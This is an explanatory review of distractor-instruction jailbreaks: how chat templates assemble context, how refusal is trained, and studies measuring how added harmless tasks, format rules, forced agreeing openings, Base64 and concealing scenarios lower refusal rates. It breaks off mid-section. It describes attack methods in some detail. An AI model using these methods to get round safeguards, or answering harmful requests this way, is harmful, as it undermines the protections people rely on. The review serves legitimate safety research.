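# Distractor Instructions as a Jailbreak Method, and the Advantage of Knowing the Default Context

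## How a chat model reads its context and refuses a request

A distractor instruction is a harmless instruction or task added to a prompt that also contains a request the model should refuse. After safety training, chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude decline many requests for help with crime, harassment or dangerous materials. But a model that declines such a request when it is sent alone may answer it when it appears among unrelated, harmless tasks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) lists distractor instructions, meaning many random requests written in a row, among the inputs that safety training fails to cover. The term also includes milder cases, such as one extra task or a demand about the format of the answer.

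An application puts its own instructions before the user's message, and the model reads both. An attacker who knows the application's instructions can tailor the distractor tasks to them.

### One text from many parts

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each identified by a number) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A conversation must be converted into such a sequence before the model can process it.

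*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts that an application assembles into the model's context: system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs. A tool is an external program, such as a search engine, that the model can call. The developer writes the system instructions, or system prompt, to set the model's role, safety rules and answer format throughout a conversation. Users usually cannot see them. Developers also use them to supply the date or to correct a behaviour they dislike without retraining the model.

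The chat template is the program that joins these parts. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn language models into assistants, every message has a role, traditionally system, user or assistant. For each message in order, the template writes an opening marker, the name of the role, the text of the message and a closing marker. It then opens an assistant turn and leaves it empty, and the model continues from there until it generates a closing marker. The model receives one flat sequence, in which only these markers separate the developer's instructions from the user's question.

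Different model families mark the same role with entirely different strings of special tokens, which *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records model by model. Some templates lack a role altogether. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt that asked for helpful and safe answers, but ran Gemma-2-9B without one because its template has no place for it. Other templates add a system prompt by default, so a developer who writes none may still be running one. In the experiments of *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the software for the Dream-7B models inserted a one-sentence system message about being a helpful assistant, while the software for the LLaDA-8B models only wrapped the user's message.

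Tool descriptions go into the same sequence. In the notation presented in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the system role holds them alongside the instructions and the persona. According to Anthropic's *Define tools* documentation, when a developer supplies tools, the company's interface builds a special system prompt from formatting instructions, the tool definitions and the developer's own system prompt, in that order. In OpenAI's guide for the gpt-oss models, a system message holds settings such as the reasoning effort and the date, while a separate developer message holds the instructions and the tools.

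The default context consists of the system prompt, tool descriptions and formatting markers that the deployed model reads before the user's first message. It changes little from one conversation to the next. It is not always secret, since Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its chat products, as Willison (2025) noted on his blog.

Take a garden shop that runs a chat assistant, and a visitor who asks it for help with vandalising a road sign. The request is a mild one from the test set of Wei and colleagues, and both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of early 2023, refused it when it came alone. Now the visitor puts two harmless tasks in the same message. The assembled text runs in this order:

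| Part of the sequence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens the system turn | Chat template |
| Descriptions of a stock search and an order lookup | Shop's developer |
| System prompt: act as the shop's assistant, answer briefly | Shop's developer |
| Markers that close the system turn and open the user's | Chat template |
| A sentence to translate and a request for a list of rivers | Visitor |
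| The request about the sign | Visitor |
| Markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's | Chat template |

The first four rows are the default context. The visitor controls only the two rows inside the user's turn, but the model computes the first word of its reply from all seven rows. To the model, the harmless tasks and the shop's demand for brevity are much the same kind of instruction, and they are in the same sequence as the request it should refuse.

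Developers intend the markers to indicate priority as well as order, so that a system prompt outranks a user and a user outranks a web page. The model has to learn this ranking, and does so imperfectly. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge a passage's source largely by its style, even when the style contradicts the marker.

### How training produces a refusal

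Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet act as an assistant. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France might respond with questions about other capitals.

Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into one. Developers collect prompts with good responses, run them through the chat template and train the model to imitate the responses. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimises

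−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the desired response, given the prompt and the response so far. The sum runs over the response only, so the model learns to answer prompts and not to write them.

A model trained with the same formula learns to refuse if some of the training prompts are harmful and each of those is paired with a polite refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, gives a rule of thumb that when about 5% of the training pairs are refusals, the model responds safely to roughly 95% of harmful prompts. Experimenters often use more. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) trained three base models on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset.

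A refusal learned this way is a piece of text like any other. It is the likeliest continuation of some contexts and an unlikely continuation of others, so every part of the context can shift its probability, including the parts that have nothing to do with harm. (Companies often add separate filters that check what goes in and what comes out. These are different programs and can fail or hold independently of the model.)

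Preference training usually follows. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, while older methods first train a second model to score responses. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model token by token towards one given answer, while preference training compares whole answers, so it can also show the model what to avoid. Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The order of these stages is less fixed than it was. DeepSeek's R1 alternated between supervised and reinforcement stages, and training for several 2026 models ends by merging separately trained specialists.

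Refusal can come from either of the first two stages of this post-training. Safety was one of the early uses of preference training, and companies have long fine-tuned their models on human or machine judgements of harmlessness. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured how a later stage affects an existing refusal habit. They made six copies of a partly pretrained model with a billion parameters, which differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining text. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from a general-purpose preference dataset.

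After supervised fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO was not aimed at refusal, but after it, the average refusal rate across three test sets fell by 32 percentage points for the copy last trained on ordinary web text before fine-tuning, and by 24 points for the copy last trained on safety-related text. On one test set, the web-text copy's rate fell by 52 points. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by looking for ten stock phrases near the start of each response. This method is crude, but a trained classifier agreed with it on at least 97% of responses. These are very small models, and a company that includes safety examples in its preference data should see less erosion.

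### Jailbreaks, injection and extraction

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues describe it using two prompts. P is a plain request for restricted behaviour, and P′ is a modified prompt that the attacker submits, hoping for a response that is on topic for P. In the garden shop example, P is the bare request about the sign, and P′ is the visitor's whole message, including the translation and the rivers.

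Their attacker has black-box access, which means using the chat window without seeing the model's weights or training data. The attacker can try successive versions of an attack and learn from the replies, but can't edit the system prompt or earlier turns. Nayan and colleagues set the same limits and also hide the system prompt from the attacker, because they study how attackers obtain it. An attacker who has read the system prompt but can't change it falls between these cases. This attacker still works through the chat window, but can test attacks on a copy of the default context before sending anything.

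In a prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker, as in a jailbreak. The hostile instructions sit inside material that the model processes for the user, such as a web page it has to summarise. Writers use these terms differently, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection if the user's message imitates a more trusted role. Distractor instructions do not need this disguise, because the user gives them openly as requests, and a user is entitled to ask for a translation.

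Prompt extraction means getting a deployed model to reveal its hidden system prompt. The attacker may have no harmful question to ask. Nayan and colleagues point out that injection or jailbreak techniques can help with extraction, but that an attack's success at one of these aims does not show that it achieves another.

### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers when the method is used. The rate depends on the number of tries and on the judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Usually, a request counts as answered if the judge marks any of up to K responses as a success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1%, ninety tries raise that chance to about 60%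 without any improvement in the attack itself.

The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One judge looked for refusal phrases and counted every response without them as a success. Another was a language model that followed a published scoring guide. It gave refusals a score of zero and rated every other response from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it was. An attack succeeded if (s + c − 2)/8 was above 0.5. Attacks that translated the request into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time under the phrase list and 2.7% under the scoring guide. The researchers read the final responses from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

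Any test of distractors carries the same risk. Suppose the shop's assistant translates the sentence, lists the rivers and says nothing about the sign. A check against a list of refusal phrases would find none and record a success. Wei and colleagues would have labelled this "unclear", because they required an on-topic response to the harmful request, though they did not grade its quality. Judges that share a scale may still set different thresholds. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counted partly successful attacks as successes when it compared judges against human labels.

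Even a strict judge may still be inaccurate. Nguyen and colleagues had not independently checked theirs, and one fiction-based attack had a 37% success rate under the scoring guide but no successes according to a third judge, a trained classifier. They also sent Llama 2, a model from 2023, each of the 50 plain requests 100 times with no attack. Under the scoring guide, half of the requests got at least one successful answer. To show that added tasks have an effect, a study has to compare them with this kind of baseline, giving the plain request the same number of tries.

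*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and if the judge and the test requests measure those quantities properly. The paper treats the system prompt as part of the configuration under test, along with settings such as sampling randomness. A rate for the garden shop's assistant therefore applies to that model with that default context, and the same model with a different system prompt must be measured separately.

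## How much extra instructions weaken refusal

To measure distraction, researchers send a model the same harmful request with and without harmless instructions and compare how often it answers. The harmless instructions take one of three forms. The first is a set of unrelated requests. In the garden shop's chat, the visitor could place the question about the road sign among such requests, as with the translation and the rivers. The second is a constraint on style or format. The visitor could ask only about the sign but insist on an answer without long words. The third is an elaborate, unrelated scenario, such as planning a village fair, in which the visitor could include the question as a side task.

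Each form adds instructions, but it can also lengthen the prompt or make the harmful request harder to spot. Either effect alone might weaken refusal, so the controls matter as much as the main reported rates.

### Unrelated requests in a row

In spring 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on 32 harmful requests, including ones about weapons, fraud, theft and harassment. OpenAI had used half of the requests to evaluate GPT-4, and the other half came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a record of people's attempts to draw harmful answers from a model. The researchers turned off random sampling and labelled every reply by hand. If the model carried out the harmless tasks but declined the harmful request, they counted the reply as a refusal.

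The main distractor attack gave the model three unrelated writing tasks, one of which contained the harmful request. A "negated" version gave it one harmless task, asked the harmful question separately, and then withdrew the task. The table shows the share of the 32 requests that drew a harmful answer under these two attacks and several other methods that add only harmless instructions.

| What the prompt added to the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
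|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Three tasks, with the request inside one of them | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| One task, withdrawn at the end | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Several unrelated poems, with the request answered in prose | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Rules on punctuation and vocabulary | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| A demand for output in JSON, a data format | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| An instruction to open with a neutral greeting | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

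On GPT-4, 0.44 means 14 of 32 requests. If we treat the 32 as a random sample of harmful requests, the 95% interval is about 28% to 61% (Wilson's method, which suits small samples). GPT-4 answered one of the 32 bare requests, for which the interval is about 1% to 16%. So the distractors had a clear effect on GPT-4, but its size is uncertain. The difference between GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 is a single request.

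The negated version withdrew the harmless task, but it also had fewer tasks and did not fold the harmful request into any of them, so the drop from 0.44 to 0.19 could come from any or all of these changes. The poem prompt also set several unrelated tasks and left them all in force, but it kept the harmful request separate, and GPT-4 answered only 4 of 32. Much of the main attack's effect probably came from folding the request into another task, which is a kind of concealment.

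The greeting is also a useful control because a refusal can begin with a greeting as easily as an answer can. It had almost no effect, so adding just any instruction is not enough. Wei and colleagues also checked whether the models could still follow prompts with the added instructions by replacing the harmful request with a harmless question about a mythical creature. All three models answered it correctly under the main distractor attack. This was only one question, but it suggests that the models could find and answer an embedded question and were not simply confused.

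Du, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Inherent Response Tendency of LLMs*, used a plainer arrangement, in which the harmful request was one item in a list of ordinary tasks. Their method, RADIAL, also chose the tasks. They took 30,000 everyday instructions and estimated how strongly each one inclined a given model to agree or to refuse. For each of 20 stock agreeing replies, they added up the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens and divided this by the sum for the tokens that the model ranked highest at each step. The average of these ratios is Tₐ. They calculated Tᵣ in the same way from 20 stock refusals, and ranked the instructions by

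score = Tₐ / Tᵣ.

The calculation requires the model's token probabilities, which a chat window does not show. Du and colleagues left out tasks such as translation and rewriting, because the models tended to apply them to the harmful request instead of answering it. The garden shop's visitor would run the same risk by adding a sentence to translate.

Du and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on five open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, judging the responses with both GPT-4 and a list of refusal phrases. With one attempt per request and GPT-4 judging, the models answered 0–9% of the requests on their own, 14–46% with randomly chosen tasks added and 31–73% with the selected tasks added. They ran further controls on the three models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The table shows the results for these three models in per cent, with four added tasks and the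 harmful request last.

| Model | Request alone | Lowest-scoring tasks | Random tasks | Top-scoring tasks | Top-scoring tasks in earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 5 | 33 | 32 | 73 | 17 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0 | 19 | 20 | 54 | 11 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 9 | 32 | 46 | 58 | 7 |

Even the lowest-scoring tasks, which should have made the model more likely to refuse, raised the rate well above that of the request alone. So part of the effect does not depend on choosing the tasks cleverly.

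The last column is the best evidence against prompt length as the explanation. In that test, the user set the same tasks one at a time and made the harmful request in the final turn. The model's context then held all the same tasks plus its own answers, but the success rate fell most of the way back to that of the bare request. This also counts against the idea that a model gets into the habit of agreeing after a few easy questions. For these models, most of the effect depended on having to answer the harmless tasks and the harmful request in the same reply.

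Baichuan2-7B gave harmful answers to 69 of the 100 requests when two selected tasks came first, but Du and colleagues judged 40 of those answers to be brief. RADIAL's highest reported success rate, 93% on the same model, counts a request as successful if either of two attempts worked. The second attempt inflates the rate, though less than when Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times.

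These models all date from 2023, and companies have since trained their models against many known jailbreaks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety in Batches?* that adding unrelated requests still works as a jailbreak. They studied batch prompting, which saves money by sending a model several questions in one call, and put one harmful question among unrelated harmless ones. They judged the answers by a majority vote of three guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text.

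On the 100 questions of JailbreakBench, a public test set, the attack succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-5.3-Chat, 66% on Claude-4.6-Sonnet and 53% on Gemini-3-Flash. When the harmful question came alone, the rate was 0% for all three. On the 313 questions of StrongREJECT, another public test set, the rates were 40.6%, 74.1% and 59.1% in the same order, compared with at most 0.6% for the question alone. Among three smaller open models, the attack succeeded on JailbreakBench 55% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 65% on Phi-4-14B and 82% on Qwen-3-8B.

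Kim and colleagues ran seven other jailbreaks for comparison. Five succeeded on no more than 4% of the JailbreakBench questions on either GPT-5.3-Chat or Claude-4.6-Sonnet. The models' resistance to older attacks did not extend to a simple list of questions.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the batch prompts averaged 906 tokens and succeeded 55% of the time, while an attack that buries the request in a long text used 6,654 tokens and succeeded 40% of the time. Another attack used 5,606 tokens to supply 128 examples of harmful questions with answers, and it never succeeded. A long prompt is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success, although these prompts also differed in content. A tighter control would be to keep the harmless questions in the prompt as plain text and tell the model not to answer them.

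A few harmless questions are enough to weaken refusal, as the success rate rose steeply over the first few and then levelled off. No general rule about the harmful question's position seems to hold across models. Kim and colleagues had the most success with it early in the batch, while Du and colleagues recommended putting it last. When Du and colleagues tested random tasks on Baichuan2-7B, the success rate ranged from 16% to 55% depending on the number of tasks and the position of the request, with no obvious pattern.

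The topic of the added questions matters more consistently. Kim and colleagues found that unrelated questions, such as school mathematics problems, weakened refusal more than related ones. Similarly, in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026), an attack on models that accept images worked better with the distraction queries furthest in meaning from the harmful request than with randomly chosen ones. The paper suggests that random queries sometimes touch on the harmful topic and set off the model's safety training.

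### Harmless constraints on style or format

A constraint on the answer adds little text and leaves the harmful request visible, so neither length nor concealment can explain much of the result. This makes it a cleaner test of an instruction's effect.

The 2023 results varied greatly from model to model. The rules on punctuation and vocabulary drew harmful answers to 7 of 32 requests from GPT-4, 8 from Claude v1.3 and 22 from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The demand for JSON had more effect than those rules on GPT-4 and much less on the other two. Wei and colleagues also tried a list of rules that invited the model to apologise and add disclaimers, and none of the three models gave a harmful answer to any request. A list of rules does not weaken refusal just by being there, so its content must matter. (They attribute the effect of style rules to competing objectives and that of unrelated requests to mismatched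 generalization.)

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tests a constraint that almost dictates the reply, an instruction to answer with a single letter. It compares prompts with and without this instruction on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. As a stand-in for refusal, the paper measures the probability that the reply begins with "I", as refusals often do. Adding the instruction cut this probability from about 0.5 to 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter.

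The experimenters also added text that gave the model a role but no format instruction. This did not produce the drop in refusal, so extra text alone cannot explain it. The format instruction weakened refusal whether they put it in the system prompt or the user's message, and they repeated the test with three phrasings.

These numbers should be read cautiously, however, because a model that follows a prompt allowing only four answers cannot refuse, whatever it would have done with more freedom. A single letter also reveals much less than a written procedure. The experiment shows that a format rule can stop a model from refusing, but not that the model would then explain how to do something dangerous.

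*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) covers some of this middle ground with seven formats, ranging from an open question through a forced choice to a demand for a concrete procedure. The paper notes that the formats also differ in how forceful the instructions are and how much detail they ask for, so the design does not isolate one cause.

Milder, neutral instructions can also reduce refusal across model types and scales, according to *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

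Developers use such instructions all the time. The garden shop's developer asks for short answers in the system prompt, so the assistant already has a style constraint before a visitor types anything.

### An unrelated scenario around the request

The third form puts the harmful request inside a larger, unrelated task. In *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024) had one language model write such scenarios and revise them based on how well they worked on a target model. Each scenario had a slot for the harmful request, so it could be reused for any request. The prompt also told the target model to begin its reply by agreeing and saying it would set the scenario aside.

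The test used 50 harmful requests. A small classifier, given both the request and the reply, counted an attack as successful only if the reply was harmful and on topic. The best scenario succeeded on 66.7% of requests to ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and 38.0% of those to GPT-4. Neither model answered any of the requests when they were sent alone.

It would be wrong to credit the scenario with all of this. Xiao and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn, using GPT-4 to write the prompts from scratch, and measured the best prompt in each condition:

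| Version of the attack | Llama 2 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario and demanded opening | 34% | 34% |
| No instruction to conceal the request in a scenario | 2% | 34% |
| Scenario, with only a short agreeing phrase as the opening | 36% | 8% |

Without the concealing scenario, the attack became much less successful on Llama 2, but the best prompt on ChatGPT worked just as well. Most of the effect on ChatGPT came from making the model announce a change of focus, so the 66.7% result there is poor evidence that a distracting scenario weakens refusal. The Llama 2 result is better evidence, but a scenario both distracts and conceals, and the test removed both at once, so it doesn't separate their effects.

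In the same experiments, the success rate depended on the default context. The best scenario succeeded on 70.0% of requests to Llama 2 without a system prompt, but on 28.7% with Llama 2's official safety system prompt.

Rowney and Ying (2026), in *Distractor-Based Jailbreaking Attacks in Language Models and Associated Changes in Chain-of-Thought Content*, got much lower success rates with a similar idea. Their prompts combined a fictional setting, an instruction to treat the request abstractly and redundant remarks. They made about 5,000 prompts from 50 randomly generated templates. A guard model judged that about 7.5% of replies from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 13.4% from Ministral-8B gave specific, actionable information.

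The gap is partly due to the papers reporting different statistics. Xiao and colleagues also generated 50 templates in a standard run, but they reported the result for the best one, whereas Rowney and Ying reported the average over all of theirs. The best result matters more to an attacker who can try many templates, but the average is a better measure of what an arbitrary distraction does. Rowney and Ying give no rate for the bare harmful requests, so readers cannot tell from their figures how much the distractors added.

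The researchers also read the models' chains of thought, the working that a model writes before its final answer. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave a harmful answer, the word "ethical" appeared about three times per response on average, compared with 0.09 times for harmless requests. Ministral-8B showed the same pattern at lower frequencies. The models often wrote about the ethics of a request and then answered it anyway, which shows that a model can recognise a problem while reasoning and still not refuse. However, because the comparison was with harmless requests, the harmful topic alone could have made the word more frequent.

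### How much concealment can do without extra tasks

Rewording a request without adding any tasks can weaken refusal as much as distractors do. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a test of Gemma-4-31B on 647 harmful requests, each written in indirect, intermediate and blunt versions. In eight tries per request, the model answered at least once for 52.6% of the indirect versions, 11.0% of the intermediate ones and 1.9% of the blunt ones.

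To check whether the indirect versions asked for something milder, the experimenters graded each answer against the original request, not its softened wording. Of the 344 requests that the model answered only when they were worded more softly, 297 (86%) had at least one answer that two separate graders both rated as harmful.

This is a serious problem for any study that hides the request while adding tasks. It applies to the scenarios of Xiao and colleagues and of Rowney and Ying, and to Wei and colleagues' main distractor attack, where the harmful request was part of a harmless task. It is much less of a problem for RADIAL and batch prompting, because there the harmful request was a separate item in a list, where a reader could spot it at once. Those two studies and the format constraints provide the strongest evidence that added instructions can weaken refusal without disguising the request.

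Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, treat added tasks as a means of concealment and put this into a formula. Suppose that a safety check gives each task i a probability εᵢ of being harmful. If a bundle contains k tasks, and the check considers each of them equally likely to be the user's real aim, the estimated probability of harmful intent is the average

r = (1/k) Σ εᵢ.

Suppose the check gives the question about the road sign a probability of 0.90, and the translation and the list of rivers 0.02 each. Alone, the question scores 0.90. In the visitor's message, the average is 0.94/3, or about 0.31, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let the message through even though it still contains the whole harmful question. This example assumes that the check averages over the prompt. A check that used the highest item score would still return 0.90 and block the message. Tian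 and Tandon note that a low score does not guarantee that the responding model will comply.

They therefore tested the idea on small open models from the Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma families, using the 100 JailbreakBench requests. Another model combined each request with a varying number of harmless tasks and rewrote them as one natural-sounding query. These queries drew out harmful answers beyond those from the direct requests. But the rewriting also changed the wording of the harmful request, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the added tasks and how much from the disguised wording. The success rate was also cumulative over all the queries tried for each request.

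Adding more tasks also had a drawback for the attacker, because several of the models carried out the original harmful request less fully as the bundle grew. Du and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that the models they tested often failed to carry out every instruction in prompts with six added tasks.

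## Why safety training gives way when instructions accumulate

Three explanations of the effect draw only on a model's training and behaviour, not its internals. On the competing objectives account, a jailbreak brings two training goals into conflict, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. On the mismatched generalization account, a jailbreak works because safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle. The simplest explanation, instruction load, is that a model follows each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grows. All three could be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions about which prompts weaken refusal and what would restore it.

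### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model for several purposes, which Wei and colleagues list as language modelling (the goal of pretraining), instruction following and safety. Some prompts make the model choose between a harmful answer and a reply that its other training has made very unlikely. If the garden shop's assistant refuses the visitor's whole message, it also refuses the harmless instructions to translate the sentence and list the rivers, and training penalises such refusals.

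Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective itself. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 builds on. Its reinforcement learning stage maximises, in outline,

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + c × average of log π(z).

Here r is a learned score for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, z is a piece of pretraining text, and β and c are fixed weights. The β term penalises responses to which π₀ gives low probability, and the last term rewards predicting ordinary text. So even if a refusal has a much higher r than other responses, the other terms can push the model towards a different response. A larger model trained on the same objective would have the same conflict.

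To test the account, Wei and colleagues wrote a list of rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. They expected instruction-following training to make the model avoid the words that normally open a refusal. Once the model had begun an answer, they expected pretraining to favour continuing over an abrupt change of course. With these rules, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to eight of the 32 requests (0.25) and Claude v1.3 to five (0.16). The models had given no harmful answers with the list that invited apologies.

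Both lists were tested on the same 32 requests, so a sign test can give the probability that every difference would fall in the same direction by chance. That probability is 1 in 128 for GPT-4 and 1 in 16 for Claude v1.3, so the GPT-4 result is fairly firm and the Claude result is only suggestive.

Unlike rules against refusal wording, ordinary distractors don't conflict directly with refusing. The shop's assistant could obey every harmless instruction, translating the sentence and listing the rivers, and decline only the question about the sign. Competing objectives can explain the success of a plain list only if the model tends to refuse either everything or nothing. This extra assumption could be true, since a model may not learn to refuse one item in five if most refusals in its training data fill the whole reply.

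A forced choice creates a stricter conflict. *When Choices Become Risks* presents 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options and no way to decline. On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o gave harmful help 1.0% of the time when the question was open-ended and 31.0% of the time when it had to choose an option and explain the choice. The rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0.0% to 72.3%.

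They then added refusal as a fifth option, so that a model could follow the format and still decline. The table shows the attack success rate on the English questions, in per cent.

| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 64.7 |

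The results for five of the six models fit the competing-objectives explanation. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, by far the smallest of the models whose size is public. It chose the refusal option only 2.0% of the time, though it refused in its own words in another 33.3% of cases, so the lack of a permitted way to refuse was evidently not its main problem.

However, the fifth option also mentions refusing, which may simply remind the model that it can refuse. In a separate test on GPT-4o, keeping the four harmful options unchanged and adding a system prompt about safety lowered the rate from 34.3% to 1.3%, the same drop as with the refusal option. A reminder was therefore enough for GPT-4o, and the refusal option might have worked the same way.

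Another control kept the harmful question but replaced the four options with harmless ones. Four models then gave concrete harmful detail in at most 2.0% of cases, compared with 26.7–71.0% when the options were harmful. They still picked options, so the multiple-choice format alone did not make them give harmful information. This is consistent with the competing-objectives explanation, because a model can complete the harmless version without doing harm. But harmful options also give the model ideas to elaborate. When the experimenters removed the options and still asked GPT-4o for an answer with an explanation, its rate of concrete harmful detail on the Chinese questions fell from 31.0% to 8.7%.

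### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that no refusal example covers. If a harmful request is written in a form that the model understands but has never learned to refuse, the model may answer.

Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 of the 32 requests in this form, and Claude v1.3 to 12. GPT-4 had learned to read the code but not to refuse harmful requests written in it. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one, but it wasn't meaningfully safer, because it could not follow coded instructions and 91% of its replies were unclear.

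Wei and colleagues put distractor instructions in the same class. The reasoning depends on a guess that safety data consist mostly of single requests, so that a harmful question among several harmless ones looks unfamiliar even though each item is ordinary. Nobody outside the companies can check this for commercial models without seeing the data, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. (Safety data can also be wrong as well as narrow, for instance if some training pairs mark the harmful answer as the better one.)

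Claude v1.3's behaviour fits the idea that a model refuses only the kinds of prompt it was trained to refuse. Evidence suggests that Anthropic trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the test failed. The model also refused a harmless question that came with the same role-play instructions, so it seems to have learned to reject the form of the prompt. Yet the main distractor attack got it to answer almost half of the harmful requests.

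*When Choices Become Risks* tested a remedy that this account suggests in a small experiment, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless questions in the same format. On 60 new harmful questions, the attack success rate fell from 65.0% to 0.0%, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless ones. In an earlier run without the harmless examples, it had started refusing harmless multiple-choice questions too. A few hundred examples were enough to fill this gap, at least for one model and one format. But the examples also taught the model to prioritize refusing over choosing an option, so competing objectives could also explain the improvement.

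Familiarity with a format may not keep a model safe if the questions change. When asked to choose and explain, Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful help on 5.7% of the Chinese questions written by people, but on 56.3%, 95.7% and 99.7% of questions in the same format written by three other language models. A mismatch between training and test inputs could explain the difference, but the generated questions may also have been closer to the boundary of what a model should refuse.

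If unfamiliar combinations weaken refusal, harmless questions added to a harmful request should weaken refusal more when they are less related to that request. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* partly tests this with 750 harmful requests and three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent with no added questions, with nine chosen at random, and with nine chosen to be as unrelated as possible.

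| Model size | No companions | Random companions | Least related companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 30.5 | 37.2 | 48.1 |
| 8 billion | 27.2 | 48.1 | 52.7 |
| 30 billion | 56.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 |

Companion instructions helped the attack on the two smaller models, and the least related ones helped most. On the largest model, they made almost no difference. The paper's own figures show success rates of 27–57% without companions, although its text describes the attack as ineffective in that condition. The attack probably succeeded without them because it disguised the harmful request in other ways in every condition, and on the largest model that disguise was enough.

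The comparison between random and unrelated companions is also limited. Both sets came from the same pool of 100 general-knowledge questions, so even the random ones had little to do with the harmful requests. The selection method favoured questions that differed from one another as well as from the request, and either property could have mattered. Most importantly, the experiment did not measure distance from the safety data, which is different from distance in meaning from a harmful request, so it cannot show that companions work by taking the prompt outside the range of safety training.

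Competing objectives and mismatched generalization can also reinforce each other. One of Wei and colleagues' attacks combined Base64 with rules against refusal wording and a demand that the reply open by agreeing. Claude v1.3 gave harmful answers to 21 of the 32 requests. Used separately, the three parts drew harmful answers to 12, 5 and none, or 17 requests at most, so at least four requests drew harmful answers only when the parts were combined. On GPT-4, the combination succeeded on 18 requests and the separate parts on 11, 8 and 7. Those separate successes could account for all 18, so there is no sign of the same effect.

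### Instruction load

A model may lose track of some of its instructions when there are many, even without a conflict or an unfamiliar format. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 20 rules to the system prompt of a real choose-your-own-adventure game, each requiring specific text under a specific condition. They called these rules guardrails, their term for any instruction whose outcome a judge can mark as a pass or a fail.

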